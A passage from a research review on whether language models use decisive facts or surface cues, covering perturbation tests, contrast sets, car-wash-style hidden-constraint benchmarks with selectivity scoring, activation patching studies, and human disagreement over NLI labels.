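However, the function name may have encouraged this. If the name refers to a maximum while the description asks for a minimum, the prompt contradicts itself, and a programmer might reasonably follow either. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the name with a neutral word, the pass rate fell to 34%. The name therefore accounts for some of the reuse, but about a third of the programs solved the old problem without it. Some of those programs may also have been correct for the altered problem, because a language model made the swaps and some may not have changed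 the required output.

Ismailov and Asanova say that 54% of the programs reacted to the change, but this figure includes any program that was wrong. The models had failed about 8% to 15% of the exercises before any edits, so fewer than 54% of the programs can have adapted correctly.

They also deleted words from the descriptions in ten steps. When they kept the function name, about 85% of the programs still passed. They describe the final prompts as having lost 90% of their words, but removing a tenth of the remaining words ten times would leave about 35%. Passing is not clearly an error here, since reconstructing a damaged request is often useful. But the models needed little of a familiar description to produce the standard solution, which may help explain why changing a single word often had no effect.

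A third test replaced ordinary words with technical ones. One exercise defines a segment as a run of "non-space characters", and the edits changed "characters" to "phonemes" (speech sounds) and then to "morphemes" (units of meaning). All six models still split the text at spaces. Ignoring the substituted word seems sensible, since it's unclear what a phoneme in a string of text would be.

### Removing the correct option

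*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a medical benchmark, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", leaving the question text unchanged. A clinician reviewed the altered questions and confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. On those 68 questions, the change reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini's from 95.6% to 79.4%, GPT-4o's from 85.3% to 48.5%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 80.9% to 42.6%.

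The edit probably makes the questions harder, although Bedi and colleagues argue that the medical reasoning is the same in both versions, so a model that reasons should do equally well on both. In the original version, a model only has to decide which option is best, while in the new one it has to be confident that every remaining option is wrong. This is especially hard when a question asks for the best next step in treatment and the second-best step is still on the list.

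A model may also have learned that "none of the other answers" is rarely correct in exams. This surface heuristic would differ from matching symptoms to a familiar diagnosis, but it would lower the score in the same way. Adding the phrase as a wrong option to other questions would help to measure this bias, because avoiding the phrase there would not lower the score.

In this test, a model cannot make the more informative kind of error, which is to choose the original answer from memory. The edit removed that answer from the list, so any wrong option the model picked would also have been wrong in the original question.

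## Does a correct answer show that the model took the decisive fact into account?

When a model gives the original answer to an altered problem, this suggests that it didn't use the change. A correct answer is harder to interpret, because a model can give it without using the fact that makes it correct. For example, a model that always answered "does not entail" would get every exception in HANS right. Researchers can detect this by pairing each question with a near-copy that has a different answer and checking whether the model gets both right.

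### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, called such a group of near-copies a contrast set. Experts take an item from a test set and make small edits that usually change the correct answer but keep the original's surface cues. For example, one original from a grammar dataset is "They demanded talks with local US commanders", where "with local US commanders" attaches to "talks". In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", "with great urgency" attaches to "demanded". A model passes a set only if it gets every item right, including the original.

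They built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. These are four of the results, in percent (the first two DROP figures are F1 scores):

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited items | Whole sets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Judging whether a film review is positive | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension with numbers | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
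| UD English | Attaching phrases such as "with great urgency" | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The last row shows that the parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of pairs. If its successes on the two versions had been independent, the figure would have been about 30% (0.647 × 0.460). The gap suggests that the parser usually chose the same attachment for both. Gardner and colleagues also attribute the result to a fixed preference based on the words before the phrase. A parser with such a preference gets one sentence of each pair right without using the words that decide the answer.

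The edited items might have been harder. To check, the researchers who had not written the items took the test on four of the datasets. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, compared with 4.6 to 15.2 points for the models on the same datasets. Difficulty could therefore explain some of the drop, but probably not most of it. Passing a contrast set is weaker evidence than failing one, because the set covers only a few of the edits that could change the answer.

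### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a question spread across social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. The question includes the distance but not the decisive fact that the car has to be at the car wash.

Opper, a company that runs a gateway to many developers' models, asked 53 models the car wash question. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 recommended driving on the first run. Only five models recommended it in all ten further runs.

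Some of the correct answers came with strange reasons. A model called Sonar recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the ten later runs it made the same argument but concluded each time that the person should walk.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also sometimes gave the correct answer without mentioning the decisive fact. In one condition of *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the model answered the question 20 times under a long set of instructions. It recommended driving in six answers and mentioned that the car had to be there in seven, but only two answers did both. The study detected each by searching for set phrases, so the counts may be slightly off.

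Li and colleagues change the errand so that they don't have to rely on the stated reasons. Someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card doesn't need the car, so the sensible answer becomes "walk". A model that recommended driving because the car was needed should change its answer, while one that has merely learned that driving is the safe answer to such questions will still recommend driving.

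### Measuring selectivity

In each of their scenarios, one action is right if a hidden constraint applies, and a surface cue favours the other. The first can be called the cautious action, which at the car wash means driving. Li and colleagues measure how often a model chooses it in two versions of the scenario:

- p_A is the share of answers that choose the cautious action when the constraint applies.
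- p_R is the share that choose it after an edit has removed the constraint.

Selectivity is the difference between them, and the balanced score is the average accuracy on the two versions:

S = p_A − p_R

balanced score = ½(p_A + 1 − p_R) = (1 + S)/2

Most tests of hidden constraints ask only the first version, so they report p_A alone. Here is how four imaginary models would score:

| Model's behaviour | p_A (the usual score) | p_R | S | Balanced score |
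|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "drive" | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always says "walk" | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Drives only when the car is needed | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

The usual test gives the first and last models the same perfect score, although the first ignores the errand. The usual score minus the balanced score is ½[p_R − (1 − p_A)]. The usual score is therefore too high for a model that applies the constraint when it is absent more often than it misses the constraint when it is present.

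Low scores on the usual test are easier to interpret. Since p_R cannot be negative, S cannot exceed p_A, so a model that often recommends walking to the car wash can't be very selective.

### Does the need for the car settle the answer?

The distance sweeps are a continuous version of this comparison. The car-wash curve had the same shape as the coffee-shop curve but was lower. Li and colleagues repeated the sweeps with a trip to fill the tank and a trip to replace a flat tyre. For each of the seven models and each of the three errands, the correlation with the coffee-shop curve was at least 0.80.

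The need for the car mostly reduced the distance at which a model switched from walking to driving. Qwen3-4B switched at 10 km for coffee and at 1 km for the car wash. The six models that failed the car-wash question switched to driving there at distances between 200 metres and 3 km. Across six wordings of each errand at its original short distance, these models preferred driving in only 9 of 108 cases.

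A correlation does not depend on how steep the curves are, so it cannot show that the shift was the same at every distance. For Qwen3-8B, the need for the car lowered the preference for walking by 8.8 log-odds at 10 metres, but by only 4.9 on average over all distances. The constraint therefore flattened this model's curve somewhat, though none of the seven car-wash curves was completely flat.

The tyre errand is weaker evidence than the other two. Li and colleagues count "drive" as correct, but they also use driving on a flat tyre as an example of an action that a situation rules out. A model might have recommended walking to the tyre shop for a good reason.

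Two further sweeps tested six of the models. One varied the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service, and the other varied the distance someone would have to carry a heavy purchase. The curves with and without the constraint again had similar shapes, though the match was weaker (correlations of 0.51 to 0.94). But the constraint had a large enough effect that most of the models chose correctly at every value tested. A model can therefore answer correctly and consistently when the decisive fact is only one influence among several, at least until a stronger cue outweighs it.

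The answer may also depend on how researchers collect it. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving for all six wordings of the car-wash question, but in Opper's it recommended driving in only one of ten runs. Li and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answer words immediately after the prompt, without letting the model write anything, while Opper required a choice and a reason. The wording and the distance also differed, so it's unclear which difference changed the result.

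### Which hidden facts do models miss?

To test a wider range of situations, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) and gave its 500 prompts to 14 models. Its misleading cues include nearness, speed and low cost, and its hidden constraints fall into five families. On the 142 basic questions where a constraint applied, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average. Their accuracy was only 61.5% on presence constraints, which require an object to be at the destination, as at the car wash, compared with 82% to 93% on the other families.

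HOB also measures prompt sensitivity directly. In 19 scenarios, Li and colleagues made the cue strong, medium or weak without changing the correct answer. The car wash, for example, could be 50 metres away, a ten-minute walk away or two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3% as the cue weakened. This is oversensitivity, in the direction that reliance on the cue would predict.

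When the constraint no longer applied, accuracy fell for 11 of the 14 models, to an average of 73.9%. This suggests some earlier correct answers came from a tendency to choose the cautious action. But the two versions of a scenario often differed in other ways. Their lengths differed by ten words on average, and only 4 of 100 audited pairs met the small-edit standard that the researchers set for their next test.

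### CORE-100

That test, CORE-100, consists of 100 scenarios, each with two versions. The versions differ by a median of two words or punctuation marks. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. All the texts are in English, and Claude helped draft them.

Human raters decided the correct answers before any model was tested. Five people judged each version of a scenario, and at least four had to agree on the better action. Two others checked that only the intended fact had changed between versions. The final test included 100 of the 141 candidates.

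Ten models then chose between two labelled options, seven times for each version. The last two columns below count the scenarios in which a model's most common choice was the same in both versions:

| Model | p_A | p_R | S | Cautious action in both | Cue's action in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 12 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 13 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 17 | 1 |
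| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 19 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 19 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 23 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 26 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 19 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 29 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 39 | 19 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | – | – |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, so the usual test would rank it first with a perfect score. But it still chose the cautious action 18% of the time after the edit removed the reason for it. Its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82 and its balanced score is (1 + 0.82)/2 = 0.91, which puts it fourth.

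In 19 scenarios, Opus usually gave the cautious answer to both the original and edited versions, so its correct answers to the originals are not evidence that it used the constraint. It may not have ignored the constraint, though, since it could have considered the edited fact and judged, for instance, that the lamp was still awkward to carry.

The usual test overstated all ten models' performance by 0.04 to 0.11 relative to the balanced score. The last two columns both record overstability, which occurred in 37 of the 100 scenarios for GPT-5.4 and 58 for Llama 4 Scout.

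The comparison favours the raters, because the judgements used to calculate their score also determined which scenarios entered the test. At least four of the five raters had to agree on each version, so their selectivity could not be below 0.6 on any scenario. Nine of the ten models scored lower than the raters' 0.87, but the confidence intervals for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 include that score. The evidence that models are less selective than the raters is therefore clear for only six of them.

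### Missing constraints and imagining them

Splitting the results by type of constraint shows that the two kinds of error have different patterns. The HOB column gives accuracy when the constraint applied, and the other two give averages over the ten CORE-100 models:

| Constraint | Example | HOB | p_A | p_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% | 73% | 19% |
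| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa that far on foot | 91.0% | 92% | 21% |
| Validity | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3% | 99.5% | 21.5% |
| Scope | The petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% | 99.6% | 21.4% |
| Procedure | The shop is closed | 81.7% | 99.7% | 28% |

When there was no reason to choose the cautious action, the models chose it at similar rates in every constraint family, but most of the constraints they missed were presence constraints. On these, GPT-5.4 chose the cautious action 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it every time. Only 16 scenarios involve presence, and Li and colleagues call this breakdown exploratory, but models show the same weakness on HOB.

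The models might have missed these constraints because they failed to infer them or gave them too little weight. Li and colleagues tested whether stating the constraint would help by adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry". Any extra clause might affect the answer, so they compared it with an irrelevant one of similar length in the same place, such as "the couch has a light gray fabric cover".

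Llama 4 Scout chose the cautious action 80% of the time with no added clause, 81% with the irrelevant clause and 97% with the explicit one. Its 16-point gain from the irrelevant clause to the explicit one was the largest, followed by 12 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. No other model gained more than 7. The models that missed the most constraints could therefore use many of them once the prompt stated them. But the phrase "too heavy to carry" itself points towards the cautious action, so the gain doesn't show that a model connected the weight with the goal.

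The irrelevant clauses changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops in accuracy when they added irrelevant clauses to word problems, perhaps because many of those clauses contained numbers that a model could include in the calculation.

### Grading can create the error

In CORE-100, a simple program reads each model's choice of option, which avoids a problem with using another model as the judge. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 of the answers under two sets of instructions. With the set that contained only the question, the correct answer and the response, its grades matched the program's every time.

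The other set described the hidden constraint from the original scenario, even when GPT-5.4 was grading the version without it. Of the 480 answers, 96 were correct answers to that version, but GPT-5.4 marked 95 of them wrong because it assumed the constraint still applied. Someone who relied on these grades would wrongly conclude that the models almost always imagined constraints that weren't there.

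This result doesn't discredit all of HOB's grades, because HOB used a different model as its judge and told it when the constraint was absent. But HOB's figures are less reliable for the versions without a constraint, where two people who regraded a sample agreed with the judge less often (75% and 87%) than on the other versions (89% to 97%).

### What one-sided tests can show

Other tests of hidden constraints include only questions where the constraint applies. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) gave eight Claude and GPT models 100 short puzzles in 20 categories. One puzzle asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, answered 80.3% correctly. In the category that includes the rental car puzzle, the average was 40.0%, and GPT-4o scored zero. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the totals of 300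 answers per model imply three.

BrainBench is good evidence of failure. An average p_A of 40% means that average selectivity on those questions can't be above 0.40, no matter how the models would answer questions where the car could stay where it was. But BrainBench has no such questions, so a model that always took the vehicle would do very well in this category. A high score there would not show that a model had noticed what the errand required.

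*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) has a similar weakness, because its test does not penalise models for finding problems in reasonable requests. Wu, Xue and colleagues tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that were impossible to fulfil, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. A model had to identify the right problem to score, so refusing everything would not have worked. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases. Wu and colleagues selected items that a strong model had failed, and they say that the benchmark does not estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use. GLM-5.1 pointed out the impossibility but went along with the request anyway on 44% of the items, which shows that noticing a problem may not affect the answer.

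One-sided scoring also makes it hard to judge a proposed fix. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that a prompt making Claude Sonnet 4.5 set out the situation and the task first raised its score on the car-wash question from 0% to 85%. A prompt that made the model recommend driving for every errand would have looked just as successful. On CORE-100, most of the prompting fixes Li and colleagues tried did not improve selectivity.

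A different weakness of CORE-100 is that choosing between two labelled options may be easier than giving advice freely. Claude Opus 4.6 got 100% on CORE-100's questions, but when it answered in its own words, it got 73% on BrainBench's physical-constraint questions and 81% on HOB's presence questions. The format may account for only part of the gap, because the questions also differ and only CORE-100's passed a human check.

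### When the question becomes famous

A model may also have seen the car-wash question and its answer in training. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky says models no longer get the question wrong because they have learned it from Reddit. She gives no test results, but the possibility makes a correct answer to this question weak evidence by itself that the model took the decisive fact into account.

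Paired scoring offers some protection against mistaking a keyword association for use of the decisive fact. A model that had learned only to answer "drive" whenever "car wash" appeared in the prompt would also recommend driving to buy the gift card, so its p_A and p_R would rise together and its selectivity would not change.

CORE-100 may not contain the original scenario, because the candidate with the same identifier as HOB's car-wash question failed the human check even after a rewrite. Li and colleagues collected the models' answers in July 2026, five months after the question spread. In one of the remaining scenarios, the choice is whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car. On average, the ten models chose driving only 46% of the time.

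## What do the models' internal computations show?

Behavioural tests can show that an answer depends on a cue, but two models can give the same answers by different computations. When a model's weights are public, researchers can examine its activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and producing an answer. The model has a list of these numbers for each token, which it updates at each layer. Its attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and its neurons respond to patterns within a single list.

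### Probes and patching

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. To build one for the judge and the actor, researchers would run the model on many sentences about payments, save the activations at one layer, and fit a classifier to predict who paid. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations at that layer contain something that distinguishes the two cases. But the model may not use that information, and the probe may have picked up something correlated with the label, such as sentence length.

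Activation patching tests whether the model uses an activation, by changing it:

1. Run the model on a donor prompt, such as "The judge was paid by the actor", and save the output of one component.
2. Run it on a second prompt, such as "The actor was paid by the judge", but replace that component's output with the saved one.
3. Compare the answer with the one the model gives without the replacement.

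The replacement is the only change to the second run, so it must have caused any difference in the answer. Ablation is a related test in which researchers set a component's output to zero or to its average.

A patch can still change the answer just because activations from another prompt disrupt the model. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) therefore uses two controls. One patches the same number of randomly chosen heads, and the other patches the suspected heads from a donor prompt that follows the same rule with different words. An effect counts only if it is larger than the effects of both controls. Researchers can also use patching to look for task structure. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) changes a fact or a rule in a logic problem to find the heads that read it.

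### A large effect with the wrong explanation

An audit of GPT-2 Small, an early model with 124 million parameters, shows why a correlation inside a model isn't enough. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave it 300 prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They varied the object among eight phrases, none of which affects who receives it. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). The failure rate for "the keys" was at least 75% in each of five runs with different random prompts.

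They looked for a cause using a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. The feature most strongly associated with failure had an automatically generated label about cryptographic keys and was about 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones. This suggested that GPT-2 had processed "keys" in the cryptographic sense, and that this had disrupted its prediction of the name.

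But when Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the feature, GPT-2's correct answers on the "keys" prompts fell from three (6.7%) to two (4.4%). In four of the five runs, a different feature had the strongest association with failure. The removed feature apparently detected the word "keys" without causing the failures, though several features together, or an earlier layer, might have caused them.

The paper doesn't report what GPT-2 wrote in place of the name. It may have continued with "the", as in "the keys to the car", which the scoring would count as a failure. In that case, GPT-2 would have been completing a familiar phrase and might not have confused John with Mary.

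### Tracing cues to particular heads

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, had more success with a cue they planted themselves. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, after inserting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. The names appeared in only about 0.3% of the training reviews, but inserting the "negative" actor's name into positive test reviews cut accuracy from 84% to 54%.

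Patching pointed to a few attention heads in the last layers, which responded to the name and pushed the answer towards its label. The first layer's neurons supplied much of the information about the name. Eshuijs and colleagues then gave the model positive reviews containing a random name, but replaced this pathway's activations with those from runs with the "negative" actor. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, compared with 63.5% when the reviews contained the actor's name. Patching this pathway therefore reproduced a little over half of the effect of the actor's name.

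Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, looked for similar pathways in larger models that they had not trained to follow a cue. Their prompts were multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option. The hint could be a user's remark such as "I think the answer is B", an earlier answer falsely attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the option, or a worked example with the wrong label.

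They took questions where the hint had changed the model's answer from right to wrong, and replaced the outputs of eight attention heads with the outputs those heads produced for the same question without the hint. This restored the right answer in 69% to 92% of cases in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Doing the same with eight random heads restored it in at most 8%. In the two models where they checked, replacing the outputs of heads chosen without using one type of hint still reversed 60% to 98% of the errors caused by that type.

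This is good evidence that those heads carry the effect of the hints. It is weaker evidence that they specialise in hints, because any influence on a multiple-choice answer may have to pass through the heads that help choose the letter. In the one small model where Gupta and colleagues traced the path between heads, the later heads also passed on the effect of random heads from the same layers. The eight heads played only a modest role when models answered in free text.

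The heads already existed after pretraining, and most of the base models followed hints when the prompt was plain text. In 12 of 13 comparisons, hints had a larger effect after a final stage of reinforcement learning than before it. Removing surface cues from a small labelled dataset would therefore not remove this kind of dependence.

### Arithmetic from many simple rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how models produce right answers, whereas the studies described so far looked for the source of wrong ones. The team gave Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and analysed the ones each model solved.

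Researchers patched in activations from unrelated problems, such as "21 + 17 =", to find the components that mattered. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the last token, where neurons in the middle and late layers raised the probability of the answer. Keeping only these components and setting everything else to its average preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by its score for the correct answer. In the layers that produced the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

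Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in an arithmetic problem. One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern, although it counted an overlap of only 60% as a match.

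Each rule fits many answers, but together they can single out one. Suppose three rules each add a point to certain numbers (only the first comes from the study):

| Rule | Point for 148 | Point for 158 | Point for 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result is between 140 and 165 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 2 |

No number except 158 gets three points, so the model answers 158 even though no single rule identified it.

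Two ablation experiments supported this account. In the first, switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. In the second, the researchers switched off neurons for several of the patterns that a problem fit. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons for patterns the problem didn't fit. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

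### Is a large set of heuristics an algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. However, heuristics and algorithms are less distinct than this suggests. A number's last digit and the block of ten it falls in are enough to identify it, so a model with accurate rules for every last digit and every block would give the right answer throughout the range they covered. Those rules could together be called a method. An electronic adder is also made of parts that each respond to a simple pattern.

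Whether the rules are reliable matters more. Llama3-8B's rules were not entirely reliable, since the model got some problems wrong. Nikankin and colleagues found that these problems had no fewer relevant neurons than the ones it got right, but the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

An algorithm such as column addition also works on numbers of any length, because it repeats the same step for each digit. A rule about results between 150 and 180 does not apply to ten-digit numbers. The study could not test this difference because it used only numbers that the model reads as a single token (up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B). The researchers acknowledge that models that read numbers digit by digit might work differently.

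These heuristics may also depend on the structure of the task rather than its surface. For example, a neuron that responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 depends on both numbers and the operation. The study is therefore not direct evidence that models do arithmetic from surface cues, and it did not test whether rewording a problem changes the answer. In the earlier study of number frequency, GPT-J multiplied some numbers much better than their neighbours. Heuristics that work better for some numbers than others could help explain this, but neither study tested that explanation.

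### Does a model know a constraint that it fails to use?

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) argues, based on 100 HOB scenarios, that models whose answers miss a hidden constraint have inferred it but fail to use it.

They trained probes to tell prompts where the hidden constraint applied from versions where an edit had removed it. They then took prompts that stated the constraint openly, and patched the last token's activations from these into the prompts that left it unstated. The patching rows below show the change in the model's preference for the correct action, in log-odds:

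| Measure | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, constraint unstated | 76.2% | 76.5% |
| Correct answers, constraint stated | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Best probe accuracy | 94.5% (layer 27) | 88.0% (layer 20) |
| Probe accuracy at layer 4 | 81.5% | 87.5% |
| Effect of patching, constraint unstated | +6.38 | −0.07 |
| Effect of patching, constraint removed | −0.84 | +0.03 |

The patch multiplied Qwen3-14B's odds of choosing the correct action by about 590 but had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that both models represent the constraint internally but fail at "routing" it into the decision.

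The probes are weak evidence that the models had inferred the constraint. Few of HOB's pairs are minimal, so a probe could separate the two versions by their length or phrasing. The researchers tested each probe on scenarios it hadn't been trained on, but that doesn't rule out differences in wording, because the same habits of phrasing can recur across scenarios, as they did in SNLI's hypotheses. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probe reached 82.0% by layer 2 and was within a point of its best score by layer 4. Layers this early are more likely to encode the words in the prompt than an unstated requirement. Qwen3-14B's probe improved more gradually, so the model's later layers may encode something beyond the wording.

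Li, Krishnan and Padman also found that the strength of the probe's signal only weakly predicted how strongly a model preferred the correct action (correlations of 0.13 and 0.22 at the best layers). They interpret this as a sign that the models fail to use information they encode. But we would also expect a weak correlation if the probes had mostly detected wording.

Patching in activations changed Qwen3-14B's decision, but those activations came from a prompt that stated the constraint, so the result doesn't show that Qwen had inferred it from the original prompt. The patch might also have copied the answer "drive" without anything about the constraint. The small effect on prompts without the constraint is evidence against this, because a copied answer should have changed the decision there too. Patching in activations from a different scenario would be a further check, and the paper mentions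 a donor-shuffling control but gives no results for it.

The null result for GPT-OSS-20B is harder to interpret. Stating the constraint raised its accuracy about as much as Qwen's, so the model could use the information. The researchers patched only one layer at the last token of the prompt, and they acknowledge that patching several layers might have worked. GPT-OSS-20B may compute its answer elsewhere, for example while generating its reasoning.

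The minimal pairs in CORE-100 would allow a better test, and Li and colleagues call probing and patching on such pairs a natural next step. In one pair, the prompts are about carrying a couch and carrying a lamp, and neither says that anything is too heavy. Researchers could patch activations from the couch prompt into the lamp prompt. If the model then switched to the cautious action, and patches from unrelated scenarios did not cause the same switch, this would be much stronger evidence that the model had inferred the constraint itself.

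## How can reliance on surface cues be told apart from genuine ambiguity?

Most of the tests so far assume that each question has one correct answer. If a question has two, a model that changes its answer after a rewording may have done nothing wrong. Apart from random variation between runs, a changed answer can have four causes:

1. The rewording changed the meaning. "The actor saw the judge with the telescope" leaves open who had the telescope, but "The judge with the telescope was seen by the actor" does not.
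2. The prompt is ambiguous. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example of asking who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one.
3. The prompt is underspecified. A film review followed by "My feedback to the film is" doesn't tell the model that only "positive" and "negative" count as answers.
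4. The model followed a surface cue.

For Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues checked that each edit removed no needed information. This kind of check catches many changes of meaning but misses ambiguity already in the original prompt.

### Do people agree on the answers?

Much of the evidence for surface heuristics comes from NLI, where people often disagree about the labels. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 100 sentence pairs from each of five NLI datasets and asked 50 people to rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable raters and unusable pairs, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

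If people disagreed only because they were careless, the ratings for a pair should cluster around one value. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted one model with a single cluster and another that allowed several, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs had a single cluster, but 20% had a second one with more than a fifth of the weight. For one such pair, the answer depended on whether swatting something has to be forceful.

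For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 100 new labels for each of about 3,100 pairs from SNLI and MNLI. They chose pairs on which only three of the original five labellers had agreed, so their figures don't show how common disagreement is overall. The new majority label differed from the original for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs, or 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets.

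Only some of these pairs are ambiguous. In one, a woman wearing headphones is sitting on a bench, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the original labellers chose "entails", but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "leaves open". The first panel was too small to give a reliable label. In another, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. The new labels split evenly between "entails" and "leaves open".

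The models Nie and colleagues tested, including BERT and RoBERTa, labeled about 90% of pairs correctly when human agreement was highest and about 50% when it was lowest. Many errors on ordinary NLI tests may therefore involve questions with no settled answer. Ambiguity doesn't explain the failures on HANS, though, because linguists agreed with nearly all of its labels.

### Stating the intended reading

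People can disagree about an item even when they read it the same way, for example about how likely a hypothesis must be to count as entailed. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 NLI items built to find out how much disagreement comes from different readings. The share of ambiguous items is high, about 35%, because the team looked for them. Annotators with linguistic training recorded every label that at least one reading supported, and rewrote each ambiguous sentence once for each reading.

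Nine crowd workers then labelled each ambiguous item they were given, followed by its rewrites. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.12 for the ambiguous items and 0.67 for the rewrites. For example, one item paired the premise that John and Anna are married with the hypothesis that they are not a couple. Five workers chose "leaves open" and four chose "contradicts". When the premise was that they are married to each other, all nine chose "contradicts".

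The workers also judged whether each rewrite was a possible meaning of the original. They accepted 96.7% of the real readings, but also 46.7% of the distractors, which the researchers had made by machine-translating the sentence into Yoruba and back. Some distractors may have been fair paraphrases, but checking whether people's answers converge once a reading is stated still seems a better test than asking whether they accept the reading.

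Adding context may not help by itself. In a second experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters two single words, two sentences, or a full paragraph and a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. They call this result exploratory, partly because longer texts are more tiring to judge, but it suggests that a clarifying clause has to settle the specific point in doubt.

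Tang and colleagues set two useful conditions for such a clause. The clarified question must have only one answer, and that answer must also be valid for the original question. A clause used to test models should also not give the answer away. When Liu and colleagues asked models to write clarifications, the results often did give it away. For a sentence about a man who "always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams", ChatGPT added that he therefore does, or does not, follow his dreams. A model could get the right label from that clause alone.

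### Can the model report the ambiguity itself?

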